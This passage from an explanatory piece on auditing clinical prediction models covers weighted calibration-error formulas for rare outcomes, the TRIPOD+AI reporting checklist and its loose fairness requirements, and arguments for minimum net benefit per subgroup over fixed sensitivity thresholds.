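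Two appendices describe possible weights for emphasizing false positives more. The first adapts the proportional idea by weighting each person by one divided by their predicted risk. But the formula then divides by the total weight, so if everyone in a group has the same prediction, the weights cancel and the error is still 0.003. The weighting changes whose errors count most within a group, but it doesn't turn the errors into percentages.

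The second, meant for severe class imbalance, gives each person with the event a weight of one divided by the prevalence, and everyone else a weight of 1. At a prevalence of 0.1%, each case counts as much as 1,000 healthy people, so the few cases have a real effect on the total. This emphasizes cases the model might miss over false positives. It also means an auditor can't read a low score as good calibration. If everyone's predicted risk is 0.1% and exactly 0.1% fall ill, the weighted formula gives an error of about 0.5 instead of zero.

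### What guidance for clinical models asks for

The main reporting standard is the *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a checklist of 27 items for studies that develop or test clinical prediction models. Several bear directly on rare labels. Researchers should:

- give the number of people and of outcome events in each analysis, and justify the sample size;
- report performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups;
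- explain how they chose any threshold;
- say whether they assessed the outcome in the same way across sociodemographic groups;
- describe any method they used for class imbalance, and any recalibration afterwards;
- describe any steps they took to address fairness, and discuss fairness when interpreting the results.

*Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* (Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) describes fairness reporting as mandatory under guidelines like this one. The obligation is loose, because the checklist doesn't specify a fairness measure or tolerance, and Collins and colleagues say it doesn't prescribe how to evaluate a model. A study could comply by reporting each group's AUC with an interval, without mentioning a false positive rate. A separate tool, *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), is for judging a study's quality and risk of bias.

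Van Calster and colleagues consider four things essential: the AUC, a calibration plot, net benefit across a range of thresholds, and a plot of predicted risks for people with and without the event. They allow sensitivity, specificity and predictive values only as additions. They suggest calibration plots by subgroup as one way to assess fairness. However, the review *Towards Clinical AI Fairness* (2024) found 184 papers that compared groups on performance and only nine that took calibration into account.

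According to Monnerat, Matos and colleagues favour setting a minimum acceptable performance for every group, tied to patient outcomes, over requiring equal metrics. Van Calster and colleagues reject using a fixed minimum sensitivity for this, because it can imply very different trade-offs between missed cases and false alarms depending on the prevalence. A minimum net benefit avoids that problem. In the audit, group B would narrowly meet a minimum net benefit of zero at a threshold of 10% and fail it at 20%.
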